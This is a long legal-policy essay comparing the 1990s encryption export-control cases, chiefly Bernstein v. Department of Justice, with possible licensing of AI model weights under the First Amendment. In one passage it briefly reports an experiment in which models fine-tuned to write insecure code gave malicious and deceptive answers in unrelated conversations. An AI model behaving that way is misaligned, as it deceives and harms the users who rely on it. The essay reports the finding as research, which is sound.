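People who think the encryption controls failed can fairly say that a delay of a few months is little to gain from restricting American developers, when the 1990s controls achieved a delay of several years. Stout's point about making use of the delay matters more when the delay is so short.

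If weights do differ from encryption, however, policy may be able to lengthen foreign developers' lag. Cipher designers needed little that the US government could withhold, but Moonshot AI's own forecast implies that losing access to foreign computing could delay each of its major releases by six months or more. A government that relied on this dependence would be controlling chips and accounts, and its restrictions on weights would serve mainly to keep foreigners from obtaining the newest models.

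To supporters of controls before publication, the lag of several months between closed and open models is useful because defenders can get the best closed models first. AISI calls this preparation time. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had measured. If open models followed four to seven months later, defenders had until sometime between August and November to find and fix the flaws those models could exploit.

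Some defenders can work that fast, as content delivery networks did when they turned off export-grade encryption after FREAK. Many operators of popular sites were much slower.

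## What Bernstein v. Department of Justice decided and left open

Daniel Bernstein won four rulings against the encryption controls between 1996 and 1999, but none of them binds a court today. The appeals court withdrew the most important one, and the government changed its rules before the judges could rehear the case. But two other appeals courts adopted the idea that source code can be speech, though one of them still upheld a ban on a program.

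### What Bernstein wanted to publish

As a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, Bernstein noticed that the arms regulations controlled encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which programmers use to detect errors and check signatures. A hash function turns an input into an output of fixed, usually smaller, size. It is one-way if nobody can feasibly work back from the output to the input. Bernstein thought the distinction was absurd because anyone could build an encryption system out of a hash function, and he wrote a system called Snuffle to prove it.

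In this kind of system, the sender and the receiver share a secret key. Both computers run the key and some other data through the hash function and get the same unpredictable numbers. The sender's computer uses these numbers to encrypt the message one character at a time, and the receiver's computer uses them to decrypt it.

Bernstein described Snuffle in an academic paper and in two C programs, one to encrypt and one to decrypt. He later added instructions in English that followed the programs almost line by line. The source code took up less than four printed pages and left out the hash function. Someone had to supply one and compile the result before it could encrypt anything, so the code was much more useful for explaining Snuffle than as a product.

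Bernstein wanted to present his work on Snuffle to other cryptographers, and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence. The Department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence to export the paper, the programs or the instructions. According to McCullagh (2003), Bernstein spent three years arguing with the government before he sued in February 1995. That June the Department said that it restricted only the source code and the English instructions, not the paper.

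### The district court

Judge Marilyn Hall Patel heard the case in San Francisco. In April 1996 she refused to dismiss it and held that source code was speech under the First Amendment. A few weeks earlier, the judge in Phil Karn's case had assumed this without deciding it, and ruled for the government.

Bernstein's lawyers filed statements from programmers and scientists, including Phil Zimmermann, Bruce Schneier and MIT professor Harold Abelson, about how they used source code. The government produced no evidence to contradict these statements, which became important on appeal.

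In December 1996, *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (Patel, 1996) held that the State Department's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint. But President Clinton had already ordered control of most encryption exports moved to the Commerce Department, so the ruling applied to rules the government was about to replace. Bernstein added the Commerce Department to his lawsuit and made the same objections to its rules.

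In August 1997 Patel ruled against those regulations too, partly because they treated encryption software differently from other software. She ordered the government not to enforce them against Bernstein or anyone else who wanted to use, discuss or publish Snuffle. Two weeks later she suspended the order while the government appealed. *Statement on the Bernstein decision* (Froomkin 1999) notes that the suspension was still in effect in June 1999. The government could therefore keep requiring licences for almost the whole time that Bernstein was winning in court.

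### The Ninth Circuit's first step

The appeal went to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states. On 6 May 1999 a three-judge panel upheld Patel's decision by two votes to one (Fletcher, Bright and Nelson, 1999).

Bernstein had brought a facial challenge, meaning that he asked the court to strike down the licensing rules as written, for everyone. He had not first applied for a licence. A 1988 Supreme Court decision about permits for newspaper vending boxes allowed such a challenge only if the rules gave officials substantial power to favour some speakers over others and were closely enough connected to expression.

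Fletcher (1999), writing for the majority in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, thought the rules obviously gave officials such power, because they could refuse a licence whenever an export might conflict with national security or foreign policy, with no more specific guidance. The government's promise to be fair made no difference, because people who depend on an official's goodwill may censor themselves even if the official never abuses the power.

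The connection to expression was harder to establish, and Fletcher relied on the statements that Bernstein had collected. Abelson gave the example of an ancient method for finding square roots, in which you start with a guess, divide the number by it, average the guess and the result, and repeat with the average until the answer is good enough. For the square root of 2, a first guess of 1 leads to 1.5 and then to 1.417, close to the true value of 1.414. Abelson showed that a few lines of source code can express this method exactly, whereas a definition of a square root doesn't explain how to find one.

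Fletcher concluded that cryptographers use source code much as mathematicians use equations and economists use graphs. Source code lets them state a method precisely, and colleagues can compile it to test whether the method is secure. She added that Bernstein's code was protected even though he could have explained his ideas another way. Adam Smith wrote *The Wealth of Nations* without equations, but that would not entitle officials to require approval for economics papers that contain them.

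The government hardly disputed that cryptographers express ideas in source code. It argued that it was regulating only what the code does, since a user can run a program without learning anything from it. Fletcher gave two answers:

- A computer cannot run source code directly. Someone has to compile it first, and programmers write it in a language that people can also read.
- Even if source code were directly functional, that could not cancel all of its protection. Computers would soon obey spoken commands, she pointed out, and the government would not thereby gain the power to license speech.

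The government also compared its rules to general laws such as building regulations. A city could use a building permit to punish a newspaper that wanted a new printing plant, but it would rarely have the chance, and courts do not treat permit laws as censorship in advance. Fletcher rejected the comparison because the export rules applied directly to source code and regularly brought scientists' work before officials.

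### The second step

Having decided that Bernstein could challenge the rules, the majority asked whether they were an unlawful prior restraint. American law does not forbid every system of advance permission. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court set out three safeguards that can make one acceptable:

1. The official must decide within a short, fixed time.
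2. A court must be able to review the decision promptly.
3. The censor must go to court to suppress the speech, and must prove the case there.

The Commerce Department's rules lacked the first two safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but the president had no deadline. An applicant who lost could appeal within the Department, which only had to answer "within a reasonable time". The rules allowed no appeal to a court. The majority did not decide whether the third safeguard applied, because the lack of the first two already made the rules unlawful.

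The government asked the judges to strike down only the rules on source code. They agreed that those rules were separable in principle, but the regulations used the same terms for devices, software and know-how, and the majority refused to rewrite the regulations line by line. It therefore left in place Patel's declaration, which covered all encryption software and related technology. Had the ruling taken effect, it would have covered more than the reasoning about source code required.

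### The dissent

Judge Thomas Nelson thought Bernstein had brought the wrong kind of case. He saw encryption source code mainly as a tool for building an encryption machine, and exporting it as conduct more than speech. Most people who obtained the code, he believed, wanted to protect their messages and had no interest in the ideas behind it. The rules also exempted printed articles, even those containing code, which suggested to him that officials were not trying to suppress discussion.

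But Nelson accepted that academics such as Bernstein use source code to express ideas. He would have sent the case back so that Patel could decide whether the government had violated Bernstein's own rights, without striking down the rules for everyone. All three judges therefore agreed that source code can be expressive, but they differed on whether people use it that way often enough to justify a challenge to the whole system.

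Judge Myron Bright, whose vote gave Fletcher her majority, partly agreed with Nelson. He wrote that the Constitution does not protect the functional side of source code, and suggested that the Supreme Court might need to consider the case.

### What the majority did not decide

Fletcher called the ruling narrow and wrote that much software "surely is not" expressive. In a footnote, the court gave no opinion on object code. Snuffle did not include any, and nobody had submitted evidence that cryptographers use object code to express ideas.

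The majority also left open how strictly courts should judge a law that regulates code without requiring advance permission. It could have chosen the strictest test, which applies to laws that target what people say, or the lenient one that the judge in Karn's case applied. It did not have to choose because a licensing system with no limits on official discretion fails under either test.

The courts did not consider whether a real emergency could justify the controls. The Supreme Court has suggested that the government may stop a publication that would directly and immediately endanger the country. In Bernstein, the government argued that strong encryption would gradually make foreign messages harder to read, but it did not argue that Snuffle, or encryption code in general, met that test.

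Fletcher suggested that the controls might also violate the privacy rights of ordinary people who needed encryption, but expressly declined to decide those issues. The ruling did not bar the government from adopting new controls with clear criteria, firm deadlines and an appeal to a judge. The majority did not decide whether such controls would be lawful for encryption source code.

### How the case ended

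The government asked for a rehearing in June 1999. On 30 September, two weeks after the White House announced that it would lift most of the controls, the court's chief judge withdrew the May opinion and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). Froomkin, a law professor who had welcomed the opinion as a major victory for the First Amendment, added a warning to his commentary that the opinion was no longer law.

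The court planned to hear the case again in December, but the rehearing never took place. In January 2000 the government stopped requiring export licenses for publicly available source code. That April the Ninth Circuit sent the case back to Patel without ruling on it. A withdrawn opinion is not a precedent, and a district judge's decisions do not bind other judges. Lawyers can still quote the reasoning in both, and a judge may find it persuasive.

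Bernstein continued the lawsuit because he considered the new rules too burdensome. In August 2002, the government's lawyer, Coppolino, replied in *Defs.' Opposition to Pls' Motion for Summary Judgment* that the case was now very different. Developers only had to send an email by the time they posted their source code, and the same applied to the matching object code.

Coppolino made further concessions at a hearing that October. He said that officials did not want researchers at conferences to send an email every time they changed an algorithm. He also said that licences were unnecessary for commercial book publishers and for people who published programs in assembly language, a readable notation for machine instructions.

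Accounts of what Patel did next differ. The case history in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* says she gave judgment for the government on 8 July 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing, meaning he had not shown the kind of harm that entitles someone to sue. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) announced the outcome on 15 October, and McCullagh reported it as a dismissal that day. Others say she found the dispute not yet ripe for a decision.

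These versions give different dates and legal labels but agree on the substance. Patel relied on the government's assurances and did not decide whether the current rules were constitutional. In the passage Bernstein quotes, she told him he could return if officials made a concrete threat to enforce the rules against him. He said he hoped they would leave him alone.

Bernstein got most of what he wanted, since he could publish his code, but he did not establish a right to do so. The government loosened its rules before the larger panel could decide the case, then promised not to enforce parts of what remained. Both steps helped Bernstein and other programmers, but they also spared the government a final decision that would have restricted it in future.

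### Junger v. Daley

Peter Junger, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio, brought a similar case that did produce a lasting precedent. He wanted to post an encryption program on the internet (Fromer, 2001, *Sixth Circuit Classifies Computer Source Code as Protected Speech*). The government allowed him to export a textbook without a licence but required one for his programs.

In July 1998 Judge James Gwin ruled for the government. He held that most people who export encryption source code want to transfer its ability to encrypt, and that in this respect the code is no different from a machine that encrypts. Nelson drew heavily on this decision in his *Bernstein* dissent the following year.

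In *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit reversed Judge Gwin's ruling on 4 April 2000, a week before the Ninth Circuit sent Bernstein's case back. The three judges unanimously held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. They compared it to a musical score, which musicians can read even though most people cannot.

The judges did not strike down the export controls. They thought a court should consider what code does when it weighs the government's reasons for restricting it, and that national security might outweigh Junger's interest in publishing. They proposed the more lenient test for content-neutral laws, which requires the government to show that the harm it fears is real and that the rule will reduce it. Because the rules had changed in January, the judges told Gwin to examine first whether Junger could still challenge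 them.

*Junger* remains binding on federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee. *In Legal First, Federal Appeals Court is Unanimous*, a press release from the ACLU, which brought the case for Junger, presents the decision as a great day for programmers. The *Junger* court stated more clearly than the *Bernstein* court that source code is protected, but it said less about how strong that protection is, because it did not strike down any licensing rule.

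### The ban on DeCSS

*Universal City Studios v. Corley* came closer to answering that. Film companies encrypted their DVDs so that only approved players could play them. In 1999 a program called DeCSS that removed the encryption appeared on the internet. Eric Corley's hacker magazine, *2600*, posted copies on its website and later linked to copies elsewhere.

The studios sued under a 1998 copyright law that forbids offering tools for breaking such protections. Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered the magazine to stop posting the program or linking to it, and the Second Circuit in New York upheld his order in November 2001 (Seltzer 2006, *Anticircumvention, Tech Mandates, and "Trusted" Systems*).

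Corley's lawyers won the argument that code can be speech. The judges held that a program does not lose protection merely because a computer can carry out its instructions, and they did not confine this to source code. They observed that a novel written in the ones and zeros of object code would still be a novel. The *Bernstein* court had avoided the issue of object code, so on this point the *Corley* ruling went further in the programmers' favour.

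Corley still lost. The judges distinguished what DeCSS could tell a programmer from what it did when run, which was to unlock films. Congress had targeted only the unlocking, so the court applied the lenient test and found that preventing unauthorised access to films was an important enough reason for the ban. It also considered that a program can work almost instantly, with little human effort, and can spread around the world just as fast. The government had made much the same argument about function in *Bernstein*, where the argument failed.

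The difference lies mainly in the kind of rule. Before publishing, Bernstein had to ask permission from officials who had no clear standard and could delay indefinitely. Congress wrote the ban on tools like DeCSS into a statute, and a judge applied it after a trial. Courts often accept a complete ban more readily than a licensing system, because the speaker knows the rule in advance and can argue against it before a judge.

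### Files for 3D-printed guns

The longest dispute since then concerns guns. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group founded by Cody Wilson, posted files for 3D printing a plastic pistol. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the group to take the files down while it decided whether they fell under the arms export rules it had once applied to Snuffle.

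Defense Distributed sued in 2015, arguing, as Bernstein had, that the government was imposing a prior restraint. In *Defense Distributed v. Department of State* (2016), the Fifth Circuit voted two to one against letting the group post the files while the case continued. The majority did not decide whether the files were protected speech. It reasoned that the group's loss would be temporary if it waited and eventually won, but that the files would stay online forever if it posted them and eventually lost. Judge Edith Jones dissented and would have treated the rules as an unlawful restraint on speech.

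In 2018 the government settled and agreed to allow publication. Several states sued to block publication, and in 2019 Robert Lasnik, a federal judge in Seattle, set aside the government's decision to allow it. He ruled on administrative grounds, including the State Department's failure to notify Congress, so this case did not resolve the free-speech issue either.

Officials then moved most civilian guns to the Commerce Department's list, as they had done with encryption in 1996. The new rules, issued in January 2020, kept controls on files that a machine can use directly to make a gun or its frame, even if someone has already posted them online. For this small class of files, the government revived the approach it had abandoned for encryption source code twenty years earlier. Another federal judge in Seattle, Richard Jones, blocked the transfer for files used to print guns, but the Ninth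 Circuit lifted his order in 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions.

New Jersey went further in 2018 and made it a crime to give such files to people in the state who are not licensed to make guns. Defense Distributed challenged that law too, and the two sides argued for years over whether a Texas or New Jersey court should hear the case.

The group also joined a challenge to federal rules on kits and partly finished parts for homemade guns. In March 2025, the Supreme Court upheld those rules by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. The dispute was whether a kit counts as a firearm under a 1968 statute. Because the rules applied to physical parts, the justices did not have to decide whether anything was speech.

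### What "code is speech" means in law

Of the five main cases, only *Bernstein* ended in a ruling on appeal that struck down a restriction, and the court withdrew it.

| Case | What the dispute was about | Was it speech? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Karn* (1996) | Source code on a disk | The judge assumed so | Control upheld, then sent back after the rules changed |
| *Bernstein* (1999) | Source code | Yes | Licensing struck down, opinion withdrawn |
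| *Junger* (2000) | Source code | Yes | Sent back after the rules changed |
| *Corley* (2001) | A program that unlocks DVDs | Yes | Ban upheld |
| *Defense Distributed* (2016) | Files for printing a gun | Not decided | Files kept offline during the case |

"Code is speech" is accurate if it means that the government cannot avoid the First Amendment just by pointing out that a computer can run the code. *Junger* and *Corley* establish this and are still good law. The government therefore has to justify its rule with evidence, and a licensing system has to limit what officials can do.

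The government can restrict code even when the code is speech. The Constitution protects much speech that the law can still regulate for a good enough reason, and Corley's program was speech when the court banned it. The *Bernstein* majority also denied outright that all code is speech, and it based its conclusion on evidence about how one group of scientists used one kind of code. Anyone seeking the same protection for another kind of file would need evidence that people use it to communicate with one another.

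## Whether model weights are protected speech

No American court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech. Under a 2026 appeals-court ruling on files for 3D-printed guns, a company that posts weights for customers to run would have a weak claim to protection, while researchers who exchange weights to check one another's findings would have a stronger one. Even if courts protected weights, a licensing law that limited officials' power could survive.

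Suppose Congress required a licence to post the weights of any model that crossed a danger threshold. To test a model, volunteers without scientific training would attempt harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a biological weapon, some with the model's help and others with only a search engine. The model would cross the threshold if the group using it did better than the other group by a margin written into the law. Developers could post all other weights without a licence.

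### Whether people use weights to communicate

The First Amendment would limit this law only if posting weights counts as expression. Rozenshtein thinks it generally does not, and compares a toy model's source code with its weights. Anyone with a basic knowledge of Python can follow the code, but the weights are a list of numbers that even an expert cannot interpret without running the model or analysing it with other software.

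A developer could answer that people learn about a model by examining its weights. Rozenshtein replies with an example from the law professor Orin Kerr's criticism of *Junger*, the ruling that source code is speech. Letting someone take a new padlock apart may be the best way to explain it, but the padlock is still not speech, because if it were, robbing a bank would also count as speech about how to rob banks.

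Weights also resemble scientific data, such as the raw output of a seismograph, which may have some protection even though few people can read it. Rozenshtein grants that weights are in a sense a compressed version of the training text. But people mainly use weights to make a computer do something, and seldom to describe anything.

In a Lawfare article with Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, Rozenshtein also argues that no human writes a model's weights, because training sets them automatically, and that no human can read them. The Supreme Court treats conduct as communication if someone intends to convey a particular message and the audience would probably understand it. Burning a flag at a protest can meet that test, but the three lawyers think weights almost never will. They regard a language model as a tool for expression, which the Constitution protects less strongly than expression itself.

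### The argument that a language model is a compilation of speech

Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, distinguishes a language model's weights from the algorithms that run it. The algorithms are instructions, which courts let governments regulate fairly freely, while the weights are data that represent an enormous collection of human speech.

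Developers choose the training texts and decide how much influence each should have, and Paradis compares them to the editor of an anthology. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media, the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive, even when algorithms do the curating. Paradis adds that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC's, so the weights reflect the editor's point of view.

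Paradis argues that model weights can be protected speech even though nobody can read the numbers. Nobody can read the etched surface of a CD or the data in a digital photograph either, but both carry protected expression. Speech also doesn't need a definite meaning, since the Constitution protects music without words. Paradis concedes that weights are much further removed from the original texts than a CD is from a recording, but finds nothing in existing law that makes this distance important. He limits the argument to language models and excludes models that play Go or predict how proteins fold.

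*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that algorithms have a better claim to protection as speech than weights do, because engineers write, read and discuss algorithms, whereas nobody discusses weights number by number.

Paradis is right that unreadable files can carry speech, but a CD player reproduces a musician's recording, whereas a language model produces sentences that nobody chose. The curation argument avoids this problem, and TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) extends it to a developer's choices about how a model should behave and what it should refuse.

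Judges may not accept that argument either. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* points out that some justices in *Moody* doubted whether curation by AI expresses any person's will, and that the court did not decide AI's legal status. In August 2026 a judge in California refused to block a state law on addictive social media feeds. According to Stanciuc's *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (2026), the judge called personalised feeds for minors a "mirror" of users' interests and held that they were not free speech. Training data reflects more deliberate choices than a feed that adjusts itself to each user, so the ruling does not refute Paradis's argument, but it shows that curation by algorithm does not always qualify as protected speech.

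### The 2026 ruling on gun files

The most relevant recent decision concerns New Jersey's ban on giving files for 3D-printed guns to unlicensed people. In February 2026, a three-judge panel of the Third Circuit unanimously upheld the dismissal of Defense Distributed's challenge to the ban (*Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*). The judges held that the First Amendment can cover computer code, but not purely functional code that nobody uses, or intends to use, for expression. Anyone claiming protection must show that the law restricts an expressive use.

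Defense Distributed had argued that all code is protected. Its files ranged from plain text about gun laws to designs ready for a 3D printer, and its complaint did not explain what each technical file did. The trial judge invited the company to add details, but it declined. The appeals court therefore left open the possibility that some gun files are speech.

The judges also reread the encryption-era cases and noted that the *Bernstein* majority had evidence that cryptographers used source code to exchange ideas, while *Junger* protected all source code because someone might use it that way. *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, by lawyers at Everytown Law who support gun control, highlights the court's conclusion that the "mere possibility of expressive use" is not enough. The court also rejected the claim that distributing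 information is always protected, and compared code to navigational charts, which other courts have refused to protect.

Under this approach, a company would struggle to claim protection for weights that its customers simply run. A university laboratory that posted weights so other researchers could test a paper's claims would have a stronger claim to protection, because Bernstein relied on evidence of that kind. The same file might then be speech when one person posts it but not when another does, which would complicate any licensing law.

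The ruling binds federal courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware. *Junger* still binds those in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, and neither decision binds judges in California, where most leading American developers are based. Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to resolve the disagreement.

### If researchers learn to read weights

Researchers can find patterns inside a model that correspond to particular ideas, and can change the model's behaviour by strengthening or weakening those patterns. But in 2024 Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein wrote in Lawfare that leading experts had needed months and a great deal of computing just to begin working out what happens inside one medium-sized model. A year later Mark and Scher still described the inner workings of models as largely a mystery.

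Better tools for interpreting weights would weaken the claim that nobody can read them, which would help a developer most in a court that followed *Junger*. They would help less under the Third Circuit's approach, which depends on how people use a file, because researchers can understand weights without using them to communicate. If researchers began sending one another altered weights to demonstrate their discoveries, they could give a court the sort of evidence that Bernstein's lawyers collected. At present they can usually explain a discovery in a paper, which the First Amendment already protects.

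### What users have a right to receive

The First Amendment protects the right to receive speech, sometimes even when the speaker has no such rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. Users might therefore have a right to read a chatbot's output even though the chatbot has no First Amendment rights.

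Character Technologies, which runs chatbots that play characters, relied on this idea in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. According to the law blog Verfassungsblog (2025), she alleged that the app was psychologically manipulative, encouraged obsessive use and failed to check users' ages. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred her claims because users had a right to receive the chatbot's output, and they compared talking to a chatbot with talking to a video game character.

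In May 2025 the federal trial judge agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but declined at that stage to hold that the output was speech, according to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* calls this a "punt". Popular accounts that say the judge ruled chatbot output unprotected therefore overstate the decision.

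Two free-speech groups urged the courts to go further. FIRE (2025) warned that without protection the government would have almost unlimited power over what AI systems may tell people. EFF argued that chatbot output often reflects human expression, including the user's instructions, but accepted regulation tailored to a particular harm. The judge did not send the question to an appeals court, and the parties announced a settlement in January 2026. The argument continues in other cases. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, in which a victim's widow says ChatGPT helped the attacker plan.

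A right to read a model's output would not necessarily include a right to its weights. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) distinguishes the two and treats releasing weights as conduct. Rozenshtein accepts some overlap between them. The government could not ban the sale of a video game just because its object code is not speech, since the ban would stop people from playing the game. But most people use AI models through online services and never need the weights, so a limit on posting weights would affect them little.

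That answer is weaker if the developer cannot afford to run its model for everyone who wants it. Moonshot AI, for instance, relied on other companies to run Kimi K3 when its own computing capacity ran out. If an American developer in that position were refused a licence, its users would have a stronger complaint.

### How strong a reason the government needs

If weights are not speech, the government needs only a rational reason for the licensing law, and preventing biological attacks is plainly one. If weights are speech, judges would apply one of two stricter tests.

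- **Intermediate scrutiny** is for laws that affect speech without singling out what it says. The law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and must not restrict much more speech than that interest requires.
- **Strict scrutiny** is mainly for laws that single out a subject or an opinion. The government must have a compelling interest and must tailor the law narrowly to it.

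Mark and Scher illustrate the difference with public service announcements. A ban on showing cannabis in these announcements would face strict scrutiny because it singles out a subject, while a ban on broadcasting any public service announcement after 10 p.m. would face intermediate scrutiny.

The choice between intermediate and strict scrutiny often decides the case. Courts applying intermediate scrutiny have accepted goals as ordinary as highway safety and saving energy as important interests, and they have frequently upheld limits on software. Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny. The table applies the main views to the imagined licensing law.

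| View | What would decide the case | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Rozenshtein: people do not generally use weights to express ideas | Whether the law has a rational purpose | Law upheld |
| Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein in Lawfare: even if weights are partly expressive, the law concerns what they do | Intermediate scrutiny | Law upheld unless officials apply it unreasonably |
| Third Circuit: protection depends on expressive use | Whether the developer can show such a use | Law upheld against most companies, less certain against researchers |
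| Mark and Scher: weights are probably not speech, but lawmakers should prepare for either test | How narrow the threshold is and whether the procedure is fair | Law probably upheld |
| Paradis: a language model is pure speech | Strict scrutiny | Law in serious doubt |

A developer who posted weights as a protest against AI regulation would at least be expressing an opinion. Rozenshtein thinks the First Amendment would apply but the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

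Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein were defending a real bill that resembled the imagined law. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that a model lacked certain extremely dangerous abilities or to take precautions against the use of those abilities. A developer cannot enforce most precautions after posting the weights, so the bill would have prevented some open releases. They compared this effect in Lawfare to that of a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though protesters cannot burn effigies until it ends. They thought a regulator would violate the Constitution by rejecting every certification unread or by setting a standard that no model could meet. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, so no court had to consider it.

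### Whether a danger test singles out content

Choosing a test is hard mainly because officials would judge a language model by the text it produces. A rule against text that helps people make biological weapons looks like a rule about a subject, and Mark and Scher see a real chance that a court would treat it that way and apply strict scrutiny. The reasoning in the *Lawfare* article suggests otherwise, because the government objects only to what the model enables someone to do.

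Safety training can also change what a model says about unrelated topics. Mark and Scher cite an experiment that trained models to write insecure computer code, after which some of them gave malicious and deceptive answers in unrelated conversations. They note that safety training can worsen political bias. A developer could therefore argue that a law forcing it to retrain a model would change the model's opinions. Mark and Scher think the purpose of the law matters more, and contrast such a law with the Chinese model DeepSeek R1's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests.

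If strict scrutiny did apply, Mark and Scher would rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). An American group wanted to teach peaceful ways of resolving conflict to two organisations that the government had designated as terrorist. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on such help, reasoning that even harmless support could strengthen a violent group. The government did not have to prove that either organisation was about to attack the United States. They think the same reasoning could cover a model that helps people make biological weapons, but that some judges would find the risk of losing control of an AI system too abstract.

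The comparison is imperfect because someone who posts weights gives them to everyone, including many people with lawful uses for them. The group in *Holder* planned to work directly with particular terrorist organisations, and the court stressed that people could still speak independently in those organisations' favour.

Foreign availability would also matter more in court than it did in the 1990s. The judge in Phil Karn's case refused to examine whether foreigners could already get the ciphers on his disk. Under strict scrutiny, a judge would have to ask what a licensing law achieves if people can download an equally dangerous model from China. *Junger* suggests a similar inquiry under intermediate scrutiny, because the government has to show that its rule will reduce a real harm. Evidence that foreign models were six months behind in the dangerous capability would help the government, but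 only until they caught up.

Paradis's alternative is to regulate algorithms or the uses of a model. For example, he thinks the government could prohibit AI systems from giving instructions for making illegal drugs. A company that runs its own model can comply by adding filters, but it cannot keep them in place on copies that other people run. For open-weight models, the government would therefore have to pursue individual users after a violation. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) concludes that the Supreme Court's decisions leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models.

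### What a licensing law would have to contain

Vagle would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights are speech. The digital-rights group CDT (2024) had likewise told the government that it might need to adapt its policy on open models to constitutional limits. Mark and Scher list four safeguards, which overlap with those the export rules in *Bernstein* lacked.

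The law should specify the test, how it is scored, what margin makes a licence necessary, and when officials may refuse one. Letting officials refuse a licence whenever a release might harm national security would repeat the main fault of the encryption rules. The federal government's current practice falls short. Conner (2026) observes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* that officials had not published the framework for reviewing new models, so it was unclear which models it covered.

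The law needs a short, fixed deadline for licensing decisions, and could treat a missed deadline as approval. Delay would hurt an AI developer more than it hurt a cryptographer, because a leading open model may keep its place for only a few months, and a six-month review could last until most of its commercial value is gone. But tests with human volunteers take time, and Mark and Scher warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. If the deadline is too short, officials may refuse a licence simply because they have not finished the review.

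If officials rule against a developer, the developer must be able to reach a judge quickly. The judge would need to see why officials considered the model dangerous, and the best evidence might be the instructions that the government wanted to suppress. Prosecutors face the same difficulty in cases about leaked secrets, where a public trial can reveal more than the original leak. A court could hear such evidence in private, though the developer's lawyers would still need to examine it.

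The government must justify refusing a license. This is in tension with the licensing systems that Mark and Scher recommend as templates, since a drug company must prove its medicine is safe before selling it. SB 1047 likewise expected developers to vouch for their models. A licensing law could reconcile the two approaches by requiring the developer to run the test and hand over the results, and requiring the government to prove in court that the model crossed the threshold.

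In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city's permit system for park events did not need the stricter procedures because the permits did not depend on what people said there. The system still needed adequate standards. The weights law might qualify for the same treatment if a court held that its danger test ignores content, but lawmakers could not count on that.

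Congress would probably have to pass a new law to require licenses for model weights. Mark and Scher doubt that agencies have enough authority under existing statutes to license models. The new law would also have to override the exemption for widely distributed software in current export rules. A Harvard Law Review essay traces that exemption to the First Amendment value of free access to information.

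A complete ban on open releases above a certain size would be legally riskier than licensing. Mark and Scher think it could be a classic prior restraint, which the government can justify only by showing that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. They know of one case where a court blocked publication on such grounds. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter with similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

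### Outside the United States

American free-speech law does not bind other governments, so a Chinese developer could not use *Bernstein* to resist regulation by the European Union or China. The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risks, and Paradis reads it as restricting how they may distribute those models. China reviews models before release, including their training data and their answers to political questions, and requires them to uphold "socialist core values".

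The First Amendment could still matter if the United States tried to block foreign weights. A developer in Beijing would have little claim to its protection, but an American who wanted to download the model could cite *Lamont* and the right to receive speech from abroad. The American would first have to persuade the court to treat a file of weights as speech rather than as a machine.

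## Whether control can work before weights are published

The US government can control a model while its developer holds the only copies of the weights. In June 2026 one letter from the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models offline worldwide within hours. But American export law mostly stops applying once a developer publishes the weights, and officials have so far let developers decide whether to publish. They have put much more effort into controlling chips.

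### Published software under current law

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), formerly the Bureau of Export Administration, now runs the export rules. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* excludes unclassified software or technology from those rules once its owner makes it available to the public without restricting further distribution. The owner can do this by putting it in a public library, presenting it at an open conference, or posting it on a website that anyone can visit. Researchers can also send an unpublished dataset or algorithm to a foreign co-author or journal editor if they intend to make it public once the journal accepts it.

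The rules still treat published encryption code more strictly than published model weights. According to BIS's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*, public encryption source code leaves the controls only after the developer has notified the Bureau by email. Since 2021 this duty has covered only non-standard cryptography, such as a cipher that the developer invented. Gun-making files are the only other exception to the rule that published material is not controlled, so a company can publish the weights of a leading AI model without notifying the government.

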